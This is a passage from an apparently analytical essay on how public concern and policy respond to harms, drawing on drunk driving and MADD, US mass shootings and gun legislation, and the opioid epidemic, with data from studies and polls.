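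Unlike MADD, the Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group, blamed the alcohol industry's advertising and talked about policy and public welfare. Reinarman thought MADD's target was safer for broadcasters, who depended on that advertising, and for alcohol producers, some of whom came to support MADD. But Lerner writes that the industry fiercely opposed a higher drinking age and lower alcohol limits for drivers, both of which would have lost it customers.

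In July 1984, President Reagan signed a law that withheld federal highway money from states that let people under 21 buy alcohol. Lerner considers it MADD's greatest achievement. Every state had a minimum age of 21 by the end of the decade. States had passed more than 700 other drunk-driving laws by the mid-1980s.

### Deaths and concern afterwards

Lerner reports that annual deaths had fallen from 25,000 to 17,000 by 1985. That comparison is shaky because comparable government estimates start only in 1982, two years after MADD began. NHTSA's *Decline In Youth Alcohol-Related Fatalities Attributed To Four Factors* (2001), a bulletin from the federal road safety agency, reports that deaths involving alcohol fell by 36 percent between 1982 and 1998. The number of drivers under 21 who had been drinking and were in fatal crashes fell by 61 percent, from 4,393 to 1,714.

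Progress then slowed. The National Safety Council's *Alcohol-Impaired Driving* reports that 48 percent of road deaths in 1982 and 30 percent in 2024 were in crashes involving a driver with a blood alcohol level over 0.08 percent, the present legal limit in most states. These crashes still killed 11,904 people in 2024.

Concern followed a different course on each measure. Attention faded, and Lerner's explanation closely resembles Hilgartner and Bosk's. Once everyone had heard the message about drunk driving, it was harder to attract coverage and donations, and public attention moved to AIDS and breast cancer. By 1997 the sociologist H. Laurence Ross was suggesting that drunk driving might be ending as a social problem, a judgement from which he explicitly excluded the number of injuries in his abstract.

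The laws against drunk driving and the stigma attached to it both lasted. States kept lowering the legal alcohol limit, and in 2021 Congress ordered a safety standard for drunk-driving prevention technology in new cars, which MADD called the most important legislation in its 41-year history. In a 2005 Gallup poll, 94 percent of Americans recognised MADD's name, although people can recognise a charity without worrying about its cause. Behaviour changed less than one might expect from people who condemn drunk driving. Survey estimates put the number of drunken trips at about 150 million in 1986 and 123 million in 1993, and Lerner cites an official estimate of more than 110 million in 2016.

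### How much of the change was MADD's doing?

MADD said on its 25th anniversary that it had helped to save 300,000 lives, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Mothers Against Drunk Driving celebrates its 25th anniversary*. A rough check suggests this is generous. By one commonly quoted estimate, there were 30,000 alcohol-related deaths in 1980, and the official figure for 2004 was 16,694. If deaths fell in a straight line between those years, about 165,000 fewer people died than if deaths had stayed at the 1980 level. The total would reach 300,000 only if deaths would otherwise have risen a good deal as traffic grew.

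Dang (2008), in *Statistical Analysis of Alcohol-Related Driving Trends, 1982-2005*, tried to separate the causes of those trends. Her model, built for NHTSA from records of fatal crashes, predicts the share of drivers in those crashes who had a blood alcohol level of at least 0.08 percent. She first held all the factors at their levels at the end of 1981, then let one set after another change as it actually had.

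| What changes after 1981 | Predicted share of drivers in 1998 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 34.9% |
| Drivers' age and sex | 27.4% |
| Age, sex and alcohol consumption | 26.9% |
| Age, sex, alcohol consumption and state alcohol laws | 21.4% |

The total fall was 13.5 percentage points. More than half of it, 7.5 points, came from the driving population getting older and including more women, changes that MADD did not cause. State laws account for another 5.5 points, or about 40 percent of the fall.

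Even that 40 percent was not due to MADD alone, since legislators and police also contributed. Dang could not test the group's own contribution because she had no readily available figures for the number of chapters in each state each year. She argues that her model captures activism indirectly, because publicity helped make the laws effective. Some of the effect attributed to the laws may also have come from a change in attitudes during the same years, which her model did not measure.

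Drink-driving also declined in other countries during the 1980s. In Australia, police had begun stopping drivers at random for breath tests. So a country could reduce drink-driving deaths in other ways, and some of the American decline might have happened without MADD.

The case that MADD raised concern about drunk driving is stronger than the case that it reduced deaths. *The rise and fall of drunk driving as a social problem* (Ross, 1997) describes a change in how people interpreted the problem in the early 1980s, with no corresponding change in the basic facts and statistics. If so, a sudden increase in harm cannot explain why concern rose when it did.

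Drunk driving had killed people's children for decades, so grief alone cannot explain why so many parents organised around 1980, or why politicians listened. The political climate might explain both. Reinarman argues that MADD's emphasis on personal responsibility fitted the Reagan years, as did the campaign urging young people to "just say no" to drugs. Lerner adds that the group drew on feminism and the protest movements of the 1960s as well as on the conservative cause of victims' rights. Meyer and Imig argue in *Political Opportunity and the Rise and Decline of Interest Group Sectors* that the political environment always affects what groups do, and therefore recommend studying all the groups with a common agenda together.

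### When campaigners have to wait for an event

Organisers often work for decades with little success until something terrible happens. Australian gun campaigners made little progress until the Port Arthur massacre. Scientists' warnings about global warming drew little public attention in the United States until the extraordinary heat and drought of the summer of 1988. If skilled, persistent people can fail for years and then succeed within weeks of an event, it seems unreasonable to say the event mattered less than they did.

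Those who think organisers matter more reply that campaigners help determine which events count. The death of Lightner's daughter met almost none of Birkland's conditions for a focusing event. Drunk driving was then killing about 70 Americans a day, and few people outside her town would have heard of this death if her mother had not publicised it. The deadliest drunk-driving crash in American history killed 27 people on a church bus in Kentucky in 1988, four years after the national drinking-age law passed.

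The reply works for drunk driving because campaigners could have built their case on any of thousands of deaths. It works much less well for Port Arthur. Campaigners could draw lessons from the massacre, but Australians would have been horrified without their help, and even skilled campaigners had been unable to make earlier shootings matter as much. Organisers may matter most when harms are small and frequent, and least when only a catastrophe can overcome opposition to reform.

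The argument also becomes circular if researchers judge promoters skilful because their problem became famous. To avoid this, they would have to measure organisation beforehand, by counting members, staff, money or prepared proposals, and then compare places with similar harm but different levels of organisation.

Records of MADD's chapters, which Dang lacked, would allow such a test. Suppose two states had similar rates of drunk-driving deaths in 1980, and MADD opened chapters in one three years before the other. If organisers matter most, coverage and new laws should also have come earlier in that state. If accumulated harm matters most, they should have come at about the same time in both states, and if single events matter most, they should have followed each state's worst crashes. Researchers would still need to check that concern was not already rising where the first chapters opened,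 since people are more likely to start a group among neighbours who agree with them.

Speeding offers a cruder comparison. It contributes to nearly three in ten American road deaths, about the same share as drunk driving, and those deaths are just as familiar and scattered. Yet no campaign against speeding is as famous as MADD, and many drivers admit to speeding without embarrassment. This fits the view that organisers make the difference. But drunk driving is also easier to condemn than driving ten miles an hour over the limit, which may partly explain MADD's success.

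## Do repeated shocks wear out concern? Mass shootings in the United States

Drunk-driving deaths became national news only after campaigners publicised them. A mass shooting can reach the national news within an hour without a campaign, and in the United States another soon follows. Congress has passed only one substantial gun-control law since the mid-1990s, even though a long series of such shocks might seem likely to build more concern than a single disaster could.

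Some people attribute this to fatigue. If they are right, each shooting should draw less attention and concern than similar ones before it. Others blame partisan division, in which case the public may be as horrified as ever while legislators keep voting as they did. Or the cause may be Senate rules, which let a minority block a popular bill. If so, reform should be easier in the states.

Mass shootings accounted for about 0.13 percent of US gun deaths between 1989 and 2014, according to *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2019). The number of mass shootings depends on the definition. Under a narrow one, which requires four deaths and excludes gang and drug violence, there were about eight a year between 2014 and 2023, nearly five a year more than in the previous decade. The Gun Violence Archive, a nonprofit, counts any incident in which at least four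 people are shot, and it recorded 690 in 2021.

### How long attention lasts

The Trace, a news site that covers gun violence, worked with a text-analysis firm to measure coverage after eight of the deadliest shootings between 2013 and early 2018. They searched millions of articles for phrases such as "gun control" and "gun violence". On average, the share of articles containing these phrases peaked at about 2 percent in the first few days and was almost back to its usual level within two weeks.

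Coverage lasted longer after February 2018, when a gunman killed 17 people at a high school in Parkland, Florida. The share of articles mentioning gun control first peaked at 4 percent and stayed above 2 percent for nearly three weeks. Student survivors then organised a campaign for stricter laws. On the day they marched in Washington and other cities, the share reached nearly 9 percent, more than twice the first peak. Coverage exceeded its first peak after only one other shooting, in San Bernardino, California, in 2015, when President Obama announced executive actions on guns about a month later. Both increases came from political action after the shooting, which fits the view that organisers and officials keep attention going.

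Internet searches follow a similar course. Axios' *The mass shooting news cycle is still short-lived* reports that search interest stayed above 5 on Google's 100-point scale for only two or three weeks after most shootings. The exception was the December 2012 shooting at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Newtown, Connecticut, which killed 20 children and six staff. Interest passed that level in ten separate weeks. Searches about the August 2019 shooting in El Paso, Texas, peaked higher than those about any other recent shooting. Axios' *Uvalde tragedy captures America's fleeting attention* reports that likes, shares and comments on news stories peaked higher after the murder of 19 children and two teachers in Uvalde, Texas, in May 2022 than after Parkland. Those figures cover only the first seven days after Uvalde, so they don't show whether people lost interest sooner.

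The subtitle of TheWrap's *Mass Shootings and Media* attributes shrinking coverage to "fatigue and resignation", but the peaks in coverage do not fit a steady decline. The Las Vegas shooting, the deadliest in modern American history, never reached 3 percent of coverage in October 2017, and a church shooting in Sutherland Springs, Texas, received very little five weeks later. The Parkland shooting, three months after that, killed far fewer people than Las Vegas but drew more attention than either.

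Reny, Newman and colleagues (2023), in *Public mass shootings cause large surges in Americans' engagement with gun policy*, also found that shootings over the past decade consistently led people to search for information, watch documentaries and sign petitions. But they studied heavily publicized shootings, so fatigue could still affect less publicized ones. As shootings become common, one may need more deaths, or younger victims, to make the front page.

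### What shootings do to opinion

In *The Effect of Real-World Events on Political Attitudes and Preference Intensity*, Baxter-King (2024) tested whether two weeks of attention is enough to change people's minds. The data were nearly 500,000 interviews from a weekly national survey that ran from July 2019 to January 2021, a period with ten mass shootings. The survey asked whether people supported background checks on all gun purchases, a ban on assault rifles, a ten-bullet limit on magazines and a ban on all guns, and Baxter-King combined the answers into one scale.

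Six of the shootings had enough interviews nearby to compare people living within ten miles with similar people more than 100 miles away. In the ten weeks after a shooting, support for restrictions among people living nearby changed by less than a tenth of a percentage point relative to the others. The margin of error rules out a change of much more than two points in either direction. There was no sign that opposite shifts among Democrats and Republicans had cancelled each other out. Baxter-King also compared answers from across the country in the 16 days before and after a shooting, and found that none of the shootings had changed support.

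After a shooting, people may keep the same opinion but care about it more. The survey measured this by having people choose between sets of policies. Someone who cares a lot about background checks should tend to pick the set that includes them, whatever else it contains. Most shootings did not affect these choices. The exceptions were the shootings in El Paso and in Dayton, Ohio, on consecutive days in August 2019, which together killed or injured more than 80 people. Afterwards, people were about four percentage points more likely to pick the set containing their preferred gun policy. A shooting in Odessa, Texas, at the end of the same month, with nearly 40 percent as many casualties, had no such effect. Even the El Paso and Dayton shootings did not change how people intended to vote for president.

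One positive result out of six is only suggestive, as Baxter-King acknowledges, but it is what one would expect if people respond only to the most exceptional shocks. Repeated shootings might have made people less responsive, because those who have followed dozens of them have already had many chances to make up their minds. The survey cannot confirm this because it began long after Americans had become used to mass shootings.

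Three earlier teams used the same panel survey from the early 2010s and reached different conclusions. One found more support for gun control among people who lived nearer to a shooting, though the average distance was 84 miles and some of the shootings had happened more than forty years before. Another found no average effect, but some evidence that the views of Democrats and Republicans living near a shooting had diverged. The third found that people who previously had no opinion had formed one. The panel interviewed people only every two years, so Baxter-King's weekly data are much better for detecting a quick reaction.

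Comparisons between people near a shooting and people far away are worse for detecting a slow change in concern than a sudden one. If concern rose gradually across the whole country over ten years, both groups would change, and the comparison would not show the rise.

### A surge that faded and a majority that lasted

National polls do show a quick reaction to the most shocking cases. After Parkland, support for stricter laws on gun sales rose seven points in Gallup's polls to 67 percent, the highest since 1993. The rise was temporary, but sources disagree on how long it lasted. The Monkey Cage (2019), a political science blog, says support had returned to its earlier level by the end of 2018, as it had after previous school shootings. A summary of Gallup's figures on the news site AllSides (2021) says it stayed elevated until 2020. Support also fell between June 2022, just after Uvalde,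 and October 2023, when Gallup's *Majority in U.S. Continues to Favor Stricter Gun Laws* put it at 56 percent.

Over a longer period, dissatisfaction with the country's gun laws has grown. Gallup found that 42 percent of Americans were dissatisfied in 2012 and 56 percent in 2022. In January 2023 the figure reached 63 percent, the highest in 23 years of polling, according to 24/7 Wall St. (2023). This looks like the lasting concern that accumulated harm is supposed to build.

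Dissatisfaction with gun laws should be interpreted carefully because it can include people who find the laws too strict. People's Pundit Daily (2014) reported that an unusual number of dissatisfied people wanted looser laws that year. Asking whether people want stricter laws avoids this problem, but the trend in support depends on the starting date. Support rose from 44 percent in 2009 to about 60 percent ten years later, but it was at least as high in 1993 as after Parkland.

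Support also fell in 2020 and 2021, even though 2021 was the worst year by the Gun Violence Archive's count. Most of the drop in 2020 came from Republicans, whose support fell by 14 points to 22 percent. In 2021 independents' support fell by 15 points, while Democrats' rose slightly to 91 percent. If concern accumulated with each shooting, support should not have fallen in those years. The polls are good evidence that most Americans have wanted stricter laws for a long time, but much weaker evidence that the accumulation of shootings is the reason.

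### More bills, in both directions

State legislatures do respond to mass shootings. Luca and colleagues collected 20,409 gun bills and 3,199 gun laws from all fifty states between 1990 and 2014, and compared states that had just had a mass shooting with those that had not. In the year after a shooting, legislators in the affected state introduced about 15 percent more gun bills, or 2.4 extra bills in an average state. By a rough estimate, one death in a mass shooting prompts as many bills as about 125 deaths in separate gun homicides. Legislators evidently find sudden, concentrated harm harder to ignore than scattered harm, which supports the decisive-event view, at least for the legislative agenda.

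The laws that passed often did the opposite of what gun-control campaigners wanted. Where Republicans controlled the legislature, the number of laws loosening gun restrictions roughly doubled in the year after a shooting. Under Democratic control, there was no significant change in either direction. Republicans who loosened the laws argued that armed teachers or bystanders could stop a gunman, so they saw a shooting as a stronger reason to loosen restrictions.

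These results have two weaknesses. Luca and colleagues paid people to read summaries of the laws and judge whether each loosened or tightened restrictions. Two readers agreed only about half the time, so the researchers used just 37 percent of the laws to analyze direction. They also found that shootings with ten or more deaths led both parties to pass more laws tightening restrictions, but that result comes from only 11 cases.

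Florida later showed both tendencies, after the Parkland shooting. Within a month, its Republican legislature raised the minimum age for buying a rifle to 21 and allowed courts to remove guns temporarily from people they judged dangerous. The next year it allowed teachers to carry guns in school.

The comparison between states measures extra laws in the state of the shooting, so it also misses responses in other states. New York, for example, passed a strict gun law about a month after the Sandy Hook shooting in Connecticut. States passed 67 new gun-control laws in 2018, more than three times as many as in 2017. The Monkey Cage partly credits the movement that the Parkland students started.

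### Votes after a shooting close to home

The number of bills can rise without any legislator changing their mind. *Are Politicians Responsive to Mass Shootings?* (Chen and Kappelman, 2026) covers the votes of 14,585 state legislators between 2011 and 2022. Chen and Kappelman used ratings by the Giffords Law Center, which campaigns against gun violence, to identify bills that would make gun laws stricter, and gave each legislator a score for each year. They then compared 90 legislators whose districts had one of 53 mass shootings with legislators whose districts had none.

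On average, the affected legislators' scores did not measurably change. The estimated change was close to zero, and the margin of error rules out a shift larger than about a fifth of the standard deviation (the typical spread in scores among legislators). Chen and Kappelman also found no effect when they looked separately at Democrats, Republicans, school shootings, and shootings that killed nine or more people. Voters in those districts did not later elect legislators with different views either.

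Sandy Hook is weak evidence for an exception. John McKinney, the Republican state senator for Newtown, helped to pass Connecticut's strict gun law of 2013, and his score moved sharply towards restriction. The shooting can hardly have caused that shift if the dates in Chen and Kappelman's figures are right, because nearly all of it had already appeared in his score for 2012, and the shooting took place in the middle of that December. Shifts that large were also common among legislators who had no shooting in their districts.

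To find out why votes change so little, Chen and Kappelman interviewed five California legislators who had represented districts where shootings took place. Democrats spoke of acting while they had the public's attention. A Republican said party leaders had warned that each tweet about gun control would add a million dollars to the cost of defending the seat. Chen and Kappelman could not confirm the threat, but found that this legislator posted nothing about a gun proposal for 181 days. Five interviews in the most polarised state cannot show how legislators behave elsewhere.

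Gun organisations add to this pressure. For many years, supporters of gun rights were better organised than their opponents and more likely to write letters or give money. According to 2006 research cited by Luca and colleagues, gun-control groups had less than a tenth as many members as the National Rifle Association (NRA). A legislator who broke with the party after a shooting could expect gun owners to remember it at the next primary, long after other voters had turned to other issues. Mothers Against Drunk Driving faced opposition from the alcohol industry, but not from a mass movement of voters who considered drink-driving a right.

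The gap has narrowed since Sandy Hook, as parents and survivors have founded large organisations of their own. That may have made Democrats more outspoken without giving Republicans a reason to change sides.

The study of votes has two limits. Legislators who already support almost every restriction, or oppose them all, have little room to move, so their scores may not reflect a change in how much they care. And a shooting as famous as Sandy Hook may affect legislators everywhere, which would hide its effect in a comparison between districts. Even so, the results fit partisan division better than fatigue, because legislators whose own constituents have just died are unlikely to have lost interest in the subject.

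### What the Senate adds

Partisan division produces different results in Congress than in the states. A party that controls a state's government can usually pass its own remedy after a shooting. In the US Senate, most bills need 60 of 100 votes to end debate, so either party can normally block the other. Each state also has two senators regardless of population, which gives extra weight to rural states where many people own guns.

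In April 2013, four months after Sandy Hook, the Senate voted on a proposal to extend background checks to sales at gun shows and online. Polls at the time put support for checks on all sales at around 90 percent. The proposal received 54 votes, a majority but short of the 60 it needed. Even if it had passed the Senate, it would still have needed to pass the Republican-controlled House.

On the same day, only 40 senators voted for a ban on assault weapons. The ban would have failed even under simple majority rule, so the Senate's 60-vote requirement cannot be the whole explanation. The requirement matters mainly because the parties disagree, which kept both measures below 60 votes. In Australia after Port Arthur, by contrast, a conservative prime minister and the opposition both backed reform.

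### The Bipartisan Safer Communities Act

In May 2022 a gunman killed ten Black people at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York. The Uvalde shooting came ten days later. On 25 June, President Biden signed the Bipartisan Safer Communities Act, the most significant federal gun law in almost three decades.

The Act required closer checks on gun buyers under 21, including a search of juvenile records. It barred more people convicted of domestic violence from owning guns, and created federal offences for gun trafficking and for buying a gun for someone who is not allowed to have one. It also paid for mental-health care, school safety and state programmes to take guns away from dangerous people. The negotiators left out a ban on assault weapons and background checks on all sales, which had failed in 2013, and did not raise the minimum age for buying a rifle.

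Fatigue alone cannot explain this law. Congress passed it after hundreds of earlier shootings, when people should have been most tired of them. The Act fits the weaker claim about accumulation better, since years of failed bills had shown the negotiators which measures Republicans would never accept. It also needed a trigger, perhaps two in quick succession. Because the Buffalo and Uvalde shootings came so close together, nobody can say whether either alone would have been enough.

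The Senate vote was 65 to 33, with 15 Republicans in favour. Only two of those 15 were facing voters that autumn, and four were about to retire. The group is small, but this is what one would expect if fear of losing the next election usually keeps Republicans voting with their party.

The Act did not satisfy the public either. Dissatisfaction with gun laws was seven points higher in January 2023 than a year earlier, before the law passed. On the day the Senate voted on the Act, the Supreme Court ruled in *New York State Rifle & Pistol Association v. Bruen* that gun restrictions must be consistent with the country's historical tradition. The ruling made many state laws easier to challenge and gave opponents of reform another institution to turn to.

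### Looser federal policy and fewer shootings

Federal policy has since moved the other way. In February 2025 President Trump ordered a review of the Biden administration's gun policies. In April the Education Department moved to end about $1 billion in school mental-health grants that the 2022 Act had funded. A tax and spending law passed that July cut the $200 federal tax on silencers and short-barrelled rifles to zero from the start of 2026.

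Public opinion did not move with the change in policy. Gallup found that support for stricter laws on gun sales held at 56 percent in the autumn of 2024. In *Gun Policy*, Newport, Neman and Fufunan (2026) review national polls and find that more Americans still want stricter laws than looser ones. The change in policy followed a change of government, which again suggests that the party in power affects policy more than public concern does.

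Meanwhile, mass shootings have become less common. *Mass Shootings in the US Fast Facts* (Boschma, Merrill and Murphy-Teixidor, 2026) reports that the Gun Violence Archive's count fell 41 percent, from 690 in 2021 to 407 in 2025, the lowest total since before the pandemic. *US on track to have historically low number of homicides in 2026* (Associated Press, 2026) also reports that the homicide rate in 30 cities was 18 percent lower than in the same period of 2025.

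If the decline continues, it will test the idea of fatigue better than anything so far. If Americans have got used to frequent shootings, as Twitter users got used to unusual temperatures, the next one on the scale of Uvalde should hold their attention longer than Uvalde did. If partisan division is the main obstacle, that extra attention will change few votes in Congress.

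## Can concern form without a founding event? The opioid epidemic

An opioid overdose, unlike a mass shooting, usually kills one person in private, and few people outside the family hear about it. Opioids, which include heroin, fentanyl and prescription painkillers such as oxycodone, were involved in about 446,000 American deaths between 1999 and 2018. No single death changed drug policy the way the Port Arthur massacre changed Australian gun law. Yet by the end of 2018, the federal government had declared a public health emergency and Congress had passed three laws dealing with opioids.

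### From OxyContin to a national emergency

Purdue Pharma began selling OxyContin, a slow-release form of oxycodone, in 1996. Many doctors had hesitated to prescribe opioids for long-term pain because patients could become addicted. *American Drug Story* (McCubbins, 2020), a thesis comparing coverage of opioids and crack cocaine, describes the pressure on doctors to prescribe more. Drug companies promised that new versions of old opioids carried little or no risk of dependence. In 2001 the commission that accredits American hospitals introduced standards that made pain a "fifth vital sign" for staff to check along with pulse and temperature.

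Around 2000, doctors and prosecutors in Maine and Appalachia began to report addiction, overdoses and pharmacy robberies linked to OxyContin. National newspapers began covering the problem in 2001, and the Food and Drug Administration strengthened the warning on the drug's label that year. People elsewhere could still see this as a local problem with one brand of pill.

The table lists later steps towards recognition of the epidemic alongside the number of deaths, which includes every fatal overdose involving an opioid, alone or with other drugs. The counts come from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). *Number of National Drug Overdose Deaths Involving Select Prescription and Illicit Drugs* (2022) covers the years up to 2007, and a separate CDC series covers the rest.

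| Year | Deaths involving opioids | Step towards recognition |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 8,050 | None; OxyContin has been on sale for three years |
| 2001 | 9,496 | National newspapers report local outbreaks of OxyContin abuse |
| 2007 | 18,516 | A Purdue affiliate pleads guilty to misleading people about OxyContin |
| 2011 | 22,784 | The CDC calls painkiller overdoses an epidemic |
| 2015 | 33,091 | Anne Case and Angus Deaton publish their paper on midlife deaths |
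| 2016 | 42,249 | Television coverage rises; Congress passes two laws |
| 2017 | 47,600 | Television coverage peaks; the government declares an emergency |
| 2018 | 46,802 | Congress passes a third law |

The early counts of opioid deaths are probably too low. According to CDC's *Drug Overdose Deaths in the United States, 2023–2024* (2026), 81 percent of overdose deaths in 2014 had a record of the specific drugs involved, compared with 96 percent in 2024. Better records explain some of the rise in opioid deaths, but overdose deaths from all drugs also rose steeply.

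Official counts recorded about 309,000 opioid overdose deaths in the United States from 1999 through 2015. The annual count was what Kingdon called a problem indicator, and it rose every year, but opioids did not become a leading national issue during that period.

The economists Case and Deaton showed in a November 2015 paper that the death rate among white Americans aged 45 to 54 had been rising since the late 1990s, while the rate for middle-aged people in other rich countries was falling. Drug and alcohol poisoning, suicide and liver disease accounted for much of the rise. Deaton had won the Nobel prize in economics a few weeks earlier, which probably helped the paper get noticed.

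Congress passed the Comprehensive Addiction and Recovery Act and the 21st Century Cures Act in 2016, and the SUPPORT for Patients and Communities Act in 2018. The Congressional Budget Office's *The Opioid Crisis and Recent Federal Policy Responses* (2022) dates the start of the crisis to the mid-1990s, about twenty years before the first of these laws.

### Less airtime than Ebola

The GDELT Project's *When Did The Media Start Covering The Opioid Epidemic?* measured the airtime that CNN, MSNBC and Fox News gave to the epidemic. The channels first gave it substantial attention in early 2016. Coverage peaked in 2017, declined towards the beginning of 2018 and revived in 2019.

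Newspapers and the broadcast networks covered opioids infrequently before 2016. *Criminal Activity or Treatable Health Condition* (McGinty and colleagues, 2015) examined stories about painkiller abuse in eight newspapers and on three television networks. Its sample included 40 percent of the newspaper stories and all the television stories. The number of stories in the sample rose nearly fivefold, from 13 in 1998 to 63 in 2012, which was still little more than one a week.

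In a second GDELT count, covering about a decade, the three cable channels mentioned the opioid epidemic 17,034 times and Ebola more than 47,000 times, according to the GDELT Project's *Opioid Epidemic Gets Little Television News Attention Over Past Decade*. CNN alone mentioned Ebola more than four times as often as opioids.

GDELT published two incorrect claims with these figures. It gives more than 67,000 opioid deaths for 2018, but that is the total for all drug overdoses. *Drug Overdose Deaths in the United States, 1999–2018* (Hedegaard, Miniño and Warner, 2020) puts that total at 67,367, of which 46,802 deaths involved opioids. GDELT also says Ebola never spread in the United States, but two nurses in Dallas caught it from a patient in 2014 and later recovered.

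Ebola killed two people on American soil but got nearly three times as many mentions as opioids, one of the country's leading causes of accidental death. Ebola did deserve a good deal of coverage, since it killed more than 11,000 people in West Africa, and the search for opioids may have missed reports that mentioned only heroin or OxyContin. Still, one would expect something like this gap from Slovic's work on dread, because Ebola was unfamiliar and seemed able to spread out of control, while most viewers had painkillers at home.

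### The rising death toll and fentanyl

The simplest explanation for the surge of attention in 2016 is that deaths had started to rise much faster. The National Center for Health Statistics' *NCHS Data on Drug Overdose Deaths* (2020) reports that the overdose death rate for all drugs grew by 10 percent a year from 1999 to 2006, by 2 percent a year until 2013, and then by 14 percent a year until 2016. These percentages understate the difference between the first and last periods, because the last increase started from a much higher level. Opioid deaths rose by about 1,400 a year in the first period and by about 5,700 a year in the last.

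Fentanyl, the third stage of the epidemic, caused most of the acceleration. Deaths involving synthetic opioids other than methadone, a group dominated by fentanyl, rose from 3,105 in 2013 to 19,413 in 2016. The Congressional Research Service's *The Opioid Crisis in the United States* (2022) reports that many users had earlier turned to cheaper heroin as officials restricted the supply of prescription pills, and that heroin became the leading opioid in overdose deaths in 2015. The change of drugs may have delayed recognition, because pills from a doctor and heroin from a dealer can look like two separate problems.

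Another study by McGinty and her colleagues, which McCubbins reviews, found that news coverage between 2013 and 2017 grew in proportion to overdose deaths, which is good evidence that the death toll mattered. But the toll does not fully explain the timing, because the CDC called painkiller overdoses an epidemic in 2011, when deaths were rising slowly. Specialists seem to have reacted to the number of deaths, while television coverage seems to have depended on how fast deaths were rising.

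Coverage was also uneven across the country. *Evaluation of Volume of News Reporting and Opioid-Related Deaths* (Hswen, 2020) matched 35,758 online news reports from 2018 and 2019 with death rates in 464 counties. Each additional death per 100,000 residents was associated with 0.4 more reports per 100,000. But at the same death rate, Northeastern counties had about ten more reports per 100,000 than Midwestern ones. Rural counties tended to have higher death rates and less coverage.

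### Famous victims and local officials

Many people remember the epidemic through famous victims such as the actor Philip Seymour Hoffman, who died in February 2014 after taking heroin and other drugs, and the musician Prince, who died of a fentanyl overdose in April 2016. If celebrity deaths were enough to create concern, it should have come much earlier. McGinty and colleagues found that among stories from 1998 to 2012 that described a particular drug user, 41 percent featured a celebrity who was not an athlete, as did 56 percent of those on television. Such stories can easily leave viewers thinking about the celebrity instead of painkillers. Prince's death may have added to the attention in 2016, but the rise on cable news seems to have started before he died.

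Local officials have a better claim. In January 2014 Peter Shumlin, the governor of Vermont, devoted his entire annual address to heroin and other opioids. Two years later, presidential candidates campaigning in neighbouring New Hampshire, which holds one of the first primaries, kept meeting voters who had lost relatives. The primary took place in February 2016, just as cable coverage was rising. The timing doesn't prove that the campaign increased coverage, and the candidates could hardly have missed the subject in a state with so many deaths. But such an effect would help explain why national television covered the epidemic more then, and why the Northeast later got more than its share of the news.

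Canadian coverage also rose in steps. Quan, Wilson and colleagues (2020), in *Reporting on the opioid crisis (2000–2018)*, examined 650 articles in *The Globe and Mail*, a national newspaper, and found that coverage peaked in 2009, 2012 and 2016, often alongside major developments in the epidemic or new reports about it. In 2016 the newspaper helped sustain coverage by publishing its own investigation into where illicit fentanyl came from, which its later articles often referred back to.

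### Who the victims were

Another explanation is that Americans paid attention because they saw the victims as white. People who hold this view usually compare the opioid epidemic with the epidemic of crack, a cheap, smokable form of cocaine that news organisations began to cover heavily in 1985. McCubbins found that *The New York Times* mostly portrayed crack users as people of colour and opioid users as white. In the 1980s and early 1990s the newspaper often treated addiction as degenerate behaviour, but by the 2010s it described addiction as a disease and called for sympathy. Its portrayal of crack users was misleading, since a national survey suggests that about 60 percent of them were white in 1988.

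The laws differed as well. In June 1986 Len Bias, a college basketball star, died of a cocaine overdose two days after the Boston Celtics drafted him. Many people assumed he had smoked crack, although friends later testified that they had been snorting powder. Four months after his death, Congress set a five-year minimum sentence for trafficking 5 grams of crack or 500 grams of powder cocaine.

Early reporting on opioids was often unsympathetic to users. McGinty and colleagues found that 66 percent of the stories describing a particular user showed that person doing something illegal. Of the stories that mentioned any solution, 64 percent mentioned law enforcement and only 3 percent mentioned expanding treatment. The share of such stories that mentioned preventive measures, such as monitoring prescriptions, rose from 10 percent in 1998–2000 to 55 percent in 2010–2012. By 2013–2017, about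 87 percent of stories focused on public health.

The change may owe less to race than to a general shift in how people see addiction. Shachar and colleagues, whose study McCubbins discusses, point out that coverage of methamphetamine in the early 1990s used the language of crime even though most users were white. McCubbins replies that they did not examine how the articles portrayed race. Another study she cites found that coverage distinguished white, suburban users of prescription pills from Black and Hispanic urban users of heroin. Both explanations could be partly right.

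They are also more about the kind of response than the amount of public concern. In September 1989, 64 percent of Americans in a poll by *The New York Times* and CBS News called drugs the country's most important problem. Opioids never came near that level. Crack could not have become a national obsession within four years if the public had to see victims as white before it would worry about a drug. Race helps explain why Congress paid for treatment in 2016 after imposing long prison sentences in 1986, but it is less useful for explaining why opioids became news.

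### Lawsuits and someone to blame

The companies that made and sold opioids are now widely blamed for the epidemic, but they were not when deaths began to rise. Among news stories from 1998 to 2012 that mentioned a cause, 57 percent mentioned illegal dealing and only 8 percent mentioned companies' failure to disclose the risks, even though Purdue's affiliate pleaded guilty in 2007.

States, counties and cities began suing manufacturers, distributors and pharmacies in large numbers in 2017, and that December a federal panel gathered many of the cases before one judge in Ohio. Cable coverage had started to rise almost two years earlier, so these lawsuits cannot have started the rise. They probably helped to revive coverage in 2019, when Oklahoma took Johnson & Johnson to trial and Purdue filed for bankruptcy. A trial gives reporters a date, a defendant and internal documents to quote, which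 a slow rise in deaths does not.

The opioid lawsuits also shifted some of the blame for the deaths from drug users to companies and doctors, whereas Mothers Against Drunk Driving had held individual drivers responsible. This shift may have made it easier for politicians to support treatment without seeming to excuse crime.

### Accumulation or many small triggers?

The strong claim about accumulation requires that any trigger be ordinary and replaceable, and the opioid epidemic meets this condition better than aviation security or Australian gun control. Opioids were involved in about 90 deaths a day in 2015, so if Prince had lived, or Case and Deaton had published a year later, another famous victim or alarming study would probably have appeared before long. The first of the three federal laws also followed no particular disaster.

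But the harm did not accumulate steadily. Attention rose while fentanyl was making the epidemic much deadlier, and nobody knows how long television networks would have ignored deaths that kept growing at the pace of 2006 to 2013. Long neglect followed by three laws in just over two years fits Jones and Baumgartner's account, in which friction delays a response while pressure builds, but it does not show that the pressure would have been enough if deaths had not started rising faster.

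Recognizing the deaths as one epidemic also depended on official records. Coroners and medical examiners reported the drugs involved, and the CDC combined the deaths into national counts. Without those counts, a governor in Vermont and a sheriff in Kentucky could each have described the deaths as a local problem. Even with the counts, more than 300,000 people died before cable news paid much attention.

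### Concern after the peak

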